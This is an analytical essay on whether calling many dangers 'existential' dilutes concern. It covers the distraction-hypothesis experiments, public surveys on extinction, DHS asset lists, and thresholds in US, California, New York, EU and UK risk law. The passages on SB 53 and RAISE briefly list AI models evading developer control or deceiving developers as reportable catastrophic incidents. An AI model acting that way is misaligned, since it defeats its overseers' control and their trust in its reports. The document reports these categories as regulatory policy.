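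A mix of severe and marginal examples is the closest match for "existential", because nuclear war stays on the list when lesser dangers are added. Dakin and colleagues expected that adding marginal examples to severe ones would disproportionately reduce perceived seriousness, but the experiments did not consistently support this. A few marginal examples therefore probably don't make a word seem much less serious, though a list made up mostly of them might.

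People could also take the word "existential" less seriously and stay just as afraid of nuclear war, because they know what a nuclear war is without the label. If the word loses force, concern would probably fall more for unfamiliar dangers, such as engineered pandemics or the loss of control over advanced AI, because listeners may have little besides the label to judge them by.

Concern can also fall when a problem seems common. Conversable Economist's *the big problem paradox* (2025) describes experiments in which people who saw figures showing that a problem was widespread were consistently less concerned about it than people who didn't. The researchers think that the number of people a problem affects influences how badly it seems to harm each of them. Hearing that twenty dangers are existential might make each seem milder in the same way. But the experiments didn't test this, because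 they varied how common a single problem was.

### The opposite fear

In the debate about AI, critics more often worry about the reverse of dilution, that the worst risks get too much attention. According to the distraction hypothesis, this takes attention away from AI's present harms, such as biased software, misinformation and lost jobs.

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop AI and investors to fund it, weakens the case for regulating AI companies, and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* the same year that speculation about future AI draws attention away from demonstrated harms and suits the technology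 industry.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, explain how one risk might draw attention away from others. People and institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so attention tends to collect in one place. They are mostly concerned with who sets the agenda, so their argument could hold even if individual citizens still worried about biased software as much as before.

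The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied to the *Nature* editorial with the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price suggested the accident rate of commercial flights, about one serious accident in 10 million, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. He thought *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have had the expertise to dismiss the danger with that much certainty.

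One objection is that the rule would prohibit almost anything, since people can always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Price accepts this in general but replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny.

He says less about distraction. He asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since regulators will have to deal with both and early decisions may constrain later ones. But he concedes that time and money are finite. His rule explains why nobody should dismiss the larger danger, but it doesn't show whether attention to that danger takes time and money from smaller ones.

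The rule also makes it hard to keep a list of existential risks short, because a low bar admits many doubtful dangers. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, which accept a very high rate of false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Emergency rooms can do this because doctors then examine each patient. Similarly, a long list of possible existential risks is useful if someone then assesses each one, but giving every risk on it the same treatment would be wasteful.

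Swoboda and colleagues tested the distraction hypothesis by breaking it into four supposed effects of existential talk: hype and investment grow, executives dominate policy while calling for self-regulation, companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians write laws for AI that does not exist yet. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether existential talk was the cause, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms.

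Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT explains that more simply. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

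They are right that the critics claimed a cause without giving evidence for it, but their own examples are selective. A bill that reaches a governor's desk has taken up legislators' time even if the governor doesn't sign it. Co-author Risto Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

### Experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the hypothesis on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

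Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits, each in five headlines with short introductions. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ between the three reading groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

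The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted P-value is the probability of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
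| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
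| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. In Study 1 they also made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if the headlines distracted people from that harm. In Study 3, participants in all four groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them, but rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

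Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 suggests distraction, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. Job losses may seem less momentous by contrast to someone who has just read about extinction, even if that person cares about them as much as before. Study 3 found no such fall in a larger sample, but it was not an exact repeat, because its participants rated every statement, while those in Study 2 rated one of each kind. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, though a small effect on perceived impact remains possible.

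The finding has persuaded some critics or confirmed a change of mind they had already made. When the paper came out, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. Hoes was cautious in a University of Zurich news release, saying that people can discuss distant dangers without necessarily becoming less alert to current ones.

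*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, points out that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, a claim that a survey of individuals cannot settle.

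These results also do not test dilution. If talk of lesser harms reduces concern about the worst ones, people who read only about immediate harms should have rated existential risks lower than the control group did. The article plots each group's ratings but does not estimate this difference. Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so other researchers could calculate it.

Even that comparison would measure the effect of the headlines' subject, not of the word "existential". To test the word directly, researchers could show two groups the same list of dangers, call a few of them "existential" for one group and all of them "existential" for the other, and ask both groups to divide a budget among the dangers. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

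### Searches, grants and agendas

Data from outside the laboratory also give little support to the distraction hypothesis. Swoboda and colleagues point to Google searches and charitable grants in 2023, when the release of GPT-4 and a series of public warnings drew attention to extinction. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after spring 2023. In a simple statistical model, increases in searches for existential risk went with fewer searches for copyright and more for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The model showed no clear effect for most other topics.

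In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years. The annual amount rose from about $114,000 to $443,000, just after the months when extinction received the most coverage. However, foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, and nobody knows what Ford would have given without the extinction warnings.

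The evidence from official agendas is mixed. Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At the British AI safety summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk covered topics related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organizers argued that other bodies were better placed to handle present harms, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that an international summit will naturally favour global dangers. Someone who works on bias in software might still reasonably say that the summit gave that problem less time.

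Search interest in existential risk fell back after the spring of 2023, while interest in present harms kept growing. Dilution could produce this pattern, but interest in most news stories also fades. The search data can't show whether wider use of the word "existential" contributed to the decline.

### How likely extinction has to be

Dilution can only do harm if people already give the worst risks special priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China how likely extinction was this century, and how likely it would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority of governments and society.

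| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 185 | 143 |
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction | 5% | 15% |
| Median chance required for top priority | 30% | 40% |
| Participants who required more than they estimated | 71.4% | 64.3% |

These thresholds are very high. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million, and most participants did not think this enough to put extinction first. Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, extinction would take priority at a tiny fraction of that probability.

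The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When the 185 Americans considered extinction by itself, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. The median answer was that the world should spend 11% of its income on this, compared with the 2% they thought it was spending. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

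People can agree that several things are the highest priority as long as they don't have to choose between them. Calling a danger existential may therefore win plenty of agreement without changing what people would pay for.

Coleman and colleagues tried to raise the priority people gave to extinction in two experiments. In one, with 1,000 participants, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, which made the scale of extinction clearer. Their median required probability was 9.5%, against 20% for the others. In the other, with 568 participants, half spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. Neither exercise changed how people divided limited resources between preventing extinction and addressing five current issues. The training lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction to 5%,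 compared with 12% in the control group.

One explanation the researchers offer is that these priorities are relatively fixed. If so, a single adjective will hardly change them, and dilution would do little damage to public opinion because the word had little effect on it in the first place. But "fixed" may be too strong. Participants leaned slightly towards preventing extinction in the city experiment and towards current issues in the training experiment, although both used much the same question and scale. The sample or the earlier questions may have affected the answers.

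The public also does not draw the line where risk researchers do. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought that humanity should prevent extinction, but they did not consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone but from which humanity recovers. Derek Parfit thought most people would miss this distinction. Restricting "existential" to its strict sense would therefore not be enough to make the public rank dangers as risk researchers do. Someone would also have to persuade people that the loss of the future matters.

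Some campaigners have concluded that the strict message does not work anyway. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilization over AI. They say this is because people are reluctant to think about death, struggle to grasp exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. They wrote before the AI industry's warnings of 2026 and were arguing for a different style of campaign.

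### Whether budgets follow the word

There appears to be no published study of whether officials spend less on the worst risks as "existential" spreads. This is the most important gap in the case for dilution, which is about what governments do. The little indirect evidence suggests that officials don't rely much on the word. In the Pact for the Future, governments called only nuclear war existential but made more new commitments on AI. Some laws also set their own thresholds.

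The closest parallel is the use of "critical" in American homeland security. In summer 2003 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) identified 160 nationally critical assets that needed protection from terrorists, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006). Later that year, under pressure from Congress, it expanded the list to 1,849. It then asked the states for more and, to be comprehensive, included everything they submitted except duplicates. By January 2006 the database held 77,069 assets, including 178 entries for nuclear power plants, 1,305 for casinos and 163 for water parks. It did not show which were more important. The inspector general concluded that the database could not yet support the resource decisions it was meant to inform.

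The label clearly no longer separated important sites from the rest, but it is less clear that the most important sites lost money as a result. CBS News reported that the department cut security grants to New York and Washington by 40% that year, which infuriated both cities. The Congressional Research Service (2006) recorded the department's reply that the database was not a list of the most critical assets and did not determine grants. Officials also still had the shorter list of 1,849, which became the starting point for a programme to protect the areas around important sites. Continuing to use a shorter list when the main one has grown too long is one way real officials can avoid the result calculated in the invented example.

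A grant programme for cities at high risk of terrorism allows a rough check of the break-even rule. It started with seven cities in 2003, and more than 60 have received grants since 2008, according to APCO International's *More Than 30 Cities Out of Federal Grant Program*. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reported that funding rose from about $96 million in 2003 to $830 million in 2005. Split equally, the 2003 budget would have given each of the seven cities about $13.7 million, and the 2005 budget would have given each of 60 cities about $13.8 million. Funding could therefore have kept pace with the number of cities if later budgets stayed at the 2005 level. The Department of Homeland Security did not use equal shares, however. It estimated each city's risk from indicators such as population density and threat.

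The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, still thought the long list shortchanged the cities in most danger, and it praised the department for cutting the number of eligible areas from 63 to 31. The department could do this because it controlled who was eligible, but nobody has similar control over which dangers speakers call existential.

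## How laws and official risk assessments draw the line

Lawmakers decide what a word means in their own laws. A word that can mean anything from extinction to a cancelled health plan makes it hard to determine whether a company must file a report or an agency must write a plan. Loose uses of "existential" are mostly absent from such laws. The US Congress tied the word to human extinction, while two US states that regulate advanced AI used "catastrophic" in their definitions and set it at a far lower level of harm.

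### What Congress meant by existential

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which added definitions of existential risk and global catastrophic risk to the U.S. Code without setting a numerical threshold for either. It defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in ..." and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

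The first definition is stricter than Bostrom's or Ord's, because a permanent world dictatorship would not meet it. But the Act also has a much looser combined term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", which covers threats that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", with no requirement that the damage be global. Read literally, the term would include a threat that could destroy only one country's power grid. The examples in the Act are all much larger: severe global pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and emerging technologies. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster-risk office, Sundaram and Mani (2025) found the criteria for choosing these examples unclear.

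The loose wording probably does little harm, because the Act mainly requires officials to study and plan. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency must report to Congress every ten years. The U.S. Code requires the report to include expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately. A danger included under the broad definition can still turn out to be unlikely or survivable.

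The two agencies commissioned the first assessment from a centre run by the research organization RAND. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, adopted a threshold from a paper written for the UN: more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage. Ordinary illness would meet this threshold every year, since cancer kills about 10 million people annually and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so they inferred that the threshold was meant for new events. They also used other measures, such as the stability of governments, because a count of deaths and dollars misses some severe harms and seems to exclude slow ones.

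Willis and colleagues also read "existential risk" more broadly than Congress had defined it. People disagree about whether humanity would survive if everyone lost their free will to some manipulative force or uploaded their minds to computers. These philosophical disputes, rather than political speeches, led them to consider well-being and the stability of institutions as well as deaths.

Climate change is a better test of whether speeches affect official assessments. President Biden had called the climate crisis existential for all of humanity, and so, Willis and colleagues note, had his defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. Yet their assessment, which his administration paid for, treats a temperature rise of 2°C as likely, and as catastrophic locally or regionally but not globally. It puts the probability of warming above 4°C, which could be catastrophic, at less than 1%. AEI's *Global Existential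 Risks* points out that the assessment does not identify climate change as an existential risk. On nuclear war, by contrast, Willis and colleagues wrote that severe ecological damage could lead to human extinction. (Their findings do not necessarily represent official policy.)

Even with careful definitions, they could not produce a simple ranking. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%, and they called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain". They also wrote that a risk should not become the only priority in public policy just because it is catastrophic or even existential.

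### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, to take effect on January 1, 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

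- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that people could easily find elsewhere does not count, and neither does lawful activity by the federal government.

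California's AI safety law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, summarize their assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

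Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and the threshold for that is lower still. Losing control of a model qualifies if one person is injured. A model deceiving its developer qualifies even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

New York has adopted almost the same definition in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act gives companies 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report an incident (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It also excludes a fall in the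 value of shares from property damage, because bad news about a large company could otherwise cause enough stock losses to meet the $1 billion threshold.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because a model is widely used or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through products and services built on the model. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss, but it presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the capabilities that create systemic risk.

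A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 narrows this down for companies by naming four systemic risks they should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The first three closely match California's list, but manipulation isn't on it, so the European approach comes closer to covering the disinformation that worried Harris and Guterres.

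American officials already used "systemic" in a different sense. Willis and colleagues cite a Homeland Security definition of systemic risk as risk that spreads between connected systems, so that one failure affects the whole. This definition describes how harm spreads, and they note that not every systemic risk is large enough to be a global catastrophe.

### Britain's five-point scale

The British government publishes a risk register for emergency planners, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). It rates the impact of each risk from 1 ("minor") to 5 ("catastrophic"). According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the score depends on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment.

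Six risks in the guide's chart score 5, including a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, a national power outage and, as of this edition, a failure of the water supply. A nuclear miscalculation between other countries scores 4. This ranking would look strange in a study of existential risk, but the register covers harm to the United Kingdom and its interests. Losing drinking water could do more immediate damage there than a distant nuclear exchange.

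The method also excludes the most extreme cases. Planners work from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) describes as the worst plausible version of a risk after planners discard highly unlikely variations. That step would presumably exclude human extinction. The register leaves the long-term effects of AI to a separate analysis of "chronic" risks, although officials must show how AI could worsen the emergencies on the main list.

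The American state laws set a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the British scale does. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that "moderate", the middle score, covers up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. An accident that killed 51 people could therefore count as catastrophic under California law but, judged by deaths, as no worse than moderate on the British scale.

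A score of 5 has practical consequences. In an update on its response to the COVID-19 inquiry, the UK Government reported that the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, had written a plan for each catastrophic risk, setting out when it would take charge of the response. If officials moved 30 more risks into the top category, the Cabinet Office would have to write 30 more plans. Dilution is supposed to work in much this way, but the top category has six entries, so it has not happened here.

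### Ten hazards out of 302

*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) examines which of the 302 hazards listed by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. It draws on a review of the research, consultations with experts and 254 responses to a survey of specialists.

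They chose ten:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear agents and nuclear winter
- radiation agents
- infrastructure disruption
- hazards related to the internet of things (everyday devices connected to the internet)
- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

They treated climate change and AI separately, as processes that could create or worsen other hazards.

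Some of these hazards are surprising. An algal bloom on its own would not come close to ending civilization, and it would be odd for a minister to call one existential. But like Liu, Lauta and Maas, Stauffer and colleagues were asking which hazards could set off a cascade when combined with certain vulnerabilities. They also set aside about 97% of the original list and urged governments to concentrate on the hazards with the greatest potential to escalate, which suggests that officials can consider a broad range of causes and still end up with a short list.

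Their thresholds for the outcome are much higher than RAND's. For a global catastrophic risk, they use the field's usual threshold, the death of at least 10% of the world's population, or a change in humanity's future course. They call the 10% figure arbitrary and note that other researchers have proposed 25%. An existential risk could cause extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. COVID-19, which they estimate killed 6 to 20 million people, may well have been a global catastrophe by RAND's figure of 10 million deaths, but it killed only about a hundredth as many people as the 10% threshold requires.

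### The thresholds in one table

The figure for 10% of humanity assumes a world population of about 8.2 billion.

| Text | Label | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal Act, 2022 | Existential risk | Human extinction | A report to Congress every ten years |
| UN and Science Council, 2023 | Global catastrophic risk | 10% of humanity (820 million deaths), or a changed future course | Advice to governments |
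| RAND, 2024 | Global catastrophic risk | Over 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, alongside other measures | Advice to the US government |
| US federal Act, 2022 | Global catastrophic risk | Significant harm or setback to civilization worldwide | A report to Congress every ten years |
| UK register, 2026 | Catastrophic impact | The top score on the worst of seven dimensions | A central government plan |
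| EU AI Act, 2024 | Systemic risk | A significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale | Duties to assess and reduce the risk |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Published safety plans and reports to the state |

Three invented events show how differently these texts work: a faulty algorithm denies one man health cover, as in Harris's speech; a cyberattack causes $2 billion of property damage; and a pandemic kills 100 million people.

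| Text | Health cover denied | $2 billion cyberattack | Pandemic killing 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Act, existential | No | No | No |
| UN and Science Council | No | No | Not by deaths alone |
| RAND's figures | No | No | Yes |
| US Act, global catastrophic | No | No | Almost certainly |
| UK register, catastrophic | No | Probably not on cost alone | Yes, if Britain suffers its share |
| EU AI Act, systemic | No, for one case | Possibly, if a highly capable general-purpose model is behind it | Only if such a model is behind it |
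| California and New York | No | Only if a model acted without meaningful human oversight or evaded control | Only if a model contributed in one of the listed ways |

The man's loss of health cover does not meet any of these thresholds. But the EU's AI Act has a separate "high-risk" category, with its own duties, that covers AI used to decide who is eligible for public healthcare and to price health insurance. European lawmakers could therefore regulate the kind of harm Harris described without calling it existential or even systemic.

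The cyberattack could count as catastrophic under California law, though it would have to be 5,000 times as costly to reach RAND's figure. The state laws consider what the AI model did as well as the size of the disaster. If criminals used a model as a tool and directed each step, the attack would fall outside California's definition, however much damage it did, unless the model had also evaded someone's control. If the model did the work alone, the same damage would count.

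The laws and risk assessments differ most on the pandemic. Its 100 million deaths would be ten times RAND's threshold but only 1.2% of humanity, well short of the 10% in the UN brief. If deaths were proportional to population, Britain would have about 840,000. The state AI laws would not apply if the virus were natural.

### What a number gains and loses

A numerical threshold gives legislators something definite to debate. Those in Sacramento could disagree about whether the line should be 50 or 100 casualties, and those in Albany could settle whether share prices counted. The phrase "significantly harm or set back human civilization" contains no specific line to debate. A clear threshold also makes penalties fairer because companies can know which risks they have to report. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

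Even when a law uses numbers, a company must still judge whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" before anything has gone wrong. With a new kind of model, it may have little evidence to rely on.

The larger problem is that one label covers very different harms. In California, 51 serious injuries and the death of everyone on Earth both count as catastrophic. So would a theft of more than $1 billion by an unsupervised AI model, even if it hurt nobody. RAND's threshold for deaths is 200,000 times higher than California's. A company that says it has "assessed catastrophic risk" may have spent its time on extinction, on fraud, or on both. SB 53 lets companies set several tiers of threshold, which would help, but does not require them to put the worst outcomes first.

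The requirement of a single incident also creates a gap. If a model contributed to 100 separate accidents that each killed 40 people, 4,000 people would be dead and none of the accidents would meet the threshold. The gradual route to catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes would mostly fall outside the law because it consists of many smaller disruptions. Willis and colleagues could include slow harms because they only had to write an assessment. Covering such harms would be much harder for a regulator, who has to show that a particular company broke a rule.

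There is still a good case for a low threshold, because nobody could enforce a rule after an extinction and smaller incidents may be the only warning anyone gets. If a model escaped its developer's control and injured 51 people, that would be important evidence of what a more capable one might do. The argument is strongest for weapons and loss of control. A billion-dollar fraud is a weaker warning of extinction, although an AI model that can commit one unsupervised is clearly very capable.

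### Is "catastrophic" widening too?

There is some evidence that the legal threshold for "catastrophic" risk is falling. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives the threshold as more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, and a later Assembly analysis gives it as more than 50. New York changed the label as well as the threshold. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, the state's 2025 bill was about "critical harm", which meant 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The final version uses "catastrophic" for a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. This is vertical concept creep, since the word now covers a milder harm.

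But the two states count as one example, because New York's amendment brought its law closer to California's. Britain's decision to move water failure into the top category is a different kind of change. Officials cited new analysis of the effects on essential services, so the change was in their estimate of the harm.

"Catastrophic" was also a weaker term than "existential" to begin with. Sundaram and Mani distinguish plain "catastrophic risk" from global catastrophic risk and describe it as inherently smaller in scale. The 2022 federal Act uses "catastrophic incident" for a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage in one area. The state laws set a low threshold even by that standard, but the word they used already covered disasters far short of the near-destruction of humanity.

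Readers are more likely to misunderstand the word outside the statute, which defines it. Even Brookings' brief account of SB 53 mentions more than 50 deaths but leaves out serious injuries, which makes the threshold sound higher than it is. A newspaper reader told that an AI company has found a "catastrophic risk" in its latest model would have no reason to guess that the law sets the threshold at 51 people killed or seriously injured.

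## Whether the word provokes disbelief and opposition

Damon Linker predicted a backlash in which people stop believing warnings they have heard too often. Even a government that ranked its dangers well could then lose voters' trust in its warnings about the worst ones.

The mechanism has five steps:

1. A speaker makes a strong claim about a danger, for instance that the world has 12 years left to keep warming within a limit.
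2. People remember the claim in a cruder form, such as that everyone will be dead in 12 years.
3. Time passes and the world does not end.
4. Listeners decide that the speaker was foolish or dishonest.
5. When the same speaker, or someone who seems to belong to the same camp, names a new danger, listeners discount that warning too.

Most of the damage depends on the claim becoming cruder. "We will all be dead in 12 years" is plainly false once the 12 years are up, but a careful warning about extinction usually gives a probability, which a few quiet years hardly test. Suppose Toby Ord is right that the chance of existential catastrophe over a century is one in six, and suppose the risk stays constant. The chance of getting through any 12 years without a catastrophe is then (5/6)^(12/100), or about 98%. Someone who thinks there is no risk would put it at 100%, so 12 uneventful years give almost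 no reason to prefer one view to the other.

People may also doubt a warning after it has helped prevent a disaster. Governments phased out the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, and someone who remembers only the warnings could take the lack of a disaster as proof that scientists had exaggerated.

Linker's own version of the argument does not depend on a failed prediction. He was responding to the journalist David Wallace-Wells, who had argued that only outright alarm could rouse people to the dangers of climate change. Linker argued in The Week that such warnings sounded too much like advertising and electioneering, so people would dismiss them as partisan on first hearing. He offered this as a judgment about American politics and cited no study.

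### "Dead in 12 years"

The clearest public example is President Donald Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026. The Associated Press reported it in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026). Trump recalled people who had said "we'll all be dead in 12 years because of global warming", and added that "nobody was dead". He said the "very same people" were now saying that "AI is going to kill us all".

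AP traced the 12 years to a 2018 UN climate report on the dangers of long-term warming of more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. AP summarized that level of warming as 12 years away, which was the early end of the report's range of 2030 to 2052. The report warned that extreme weather would become more dangerous and said that cutting pollution could prevent 100 million premature deaths over the next 82 years, but it did not predict that everyone would die. Trump also said that the planet had been cooling, but according to AP it had warmed by about 0.45°C in the previous 12 years.

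Trump was therefore mocking a claim the report never made. The report's actual claim still looks fairly accurate, since newer studies project that the world will pass 1.5°C within the next few years. Even the crude version had not yet been proved wrong when he spoke, because 12 years from 2018 is 2030.

But the crude version came from a supporter of climate policy, not from him. In January 2019, within months of the report, the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that young people felt the world would end in 12 years if nobody dealt with climate change. This turned a temperature threshold into the end of the world. She later said she had not meant it literally, but opponents have quoted it ever since.

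The argument about failed predictions also predated the dispute over AI. A year earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that climate predictions by the UN and others "were wrong" and that "stupid people" had made them, as reported in Axios' *Greatest con job* (2025). In 2026 he extended the argument to AI, as the last step of the mechanism describes.

The description of them as the same people fits António Guterres, who had put runaway AI and the climate crisis on one list of existential threats six days before Trump's speech. Using the same label for both makes it easier for an opponent to treat two separate scientific questions as one habit of exaggeration. The description does not fit Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, whose warnings that month were about their own companies' products.

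More careful wording might not have helped. A UN scientific panel had just published a brief on AI that, in AP's summary, warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Even after this measured warning, Trump described the other side as predicting that robots would attack. Guterres had made this easier by talking about "killer robots" less than an hour before, although he meant weapons that select human targets on their own. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told AP that one man had turned the issue into a science-fiction film and the other into "a nonissue". He said both were pushing people to pick a team when they should be discussing how to control powerful autonomous systems.

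The speech shows that a politician can use an exaggerated old warning against a new one, but it cannot show that the old warning changed what he or anyone listening believed. Testing that requires experiments, and most of the relevant ones are about climate change.

### Dire messages

*Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), by the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, is the study most often cited as evidence of backlash. They proposed that many people need to see the world as just, orderly and stable. News of an undeserved catastrophe threatens that belief, and denying the catastrophe is one way to protect it.

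*Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the study's first experiment, in which 97 Berkeley undergraduates answered questions about their politics, their scepticism about global warming and their belief in a just world. They then read a news article that began with facts from the UN's climate panel and ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions, with half the students reading each version. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical, especially those who believed strongly in a just world. Students who read about solutions became more open to the evidence and had more faith that science could solve the problem.

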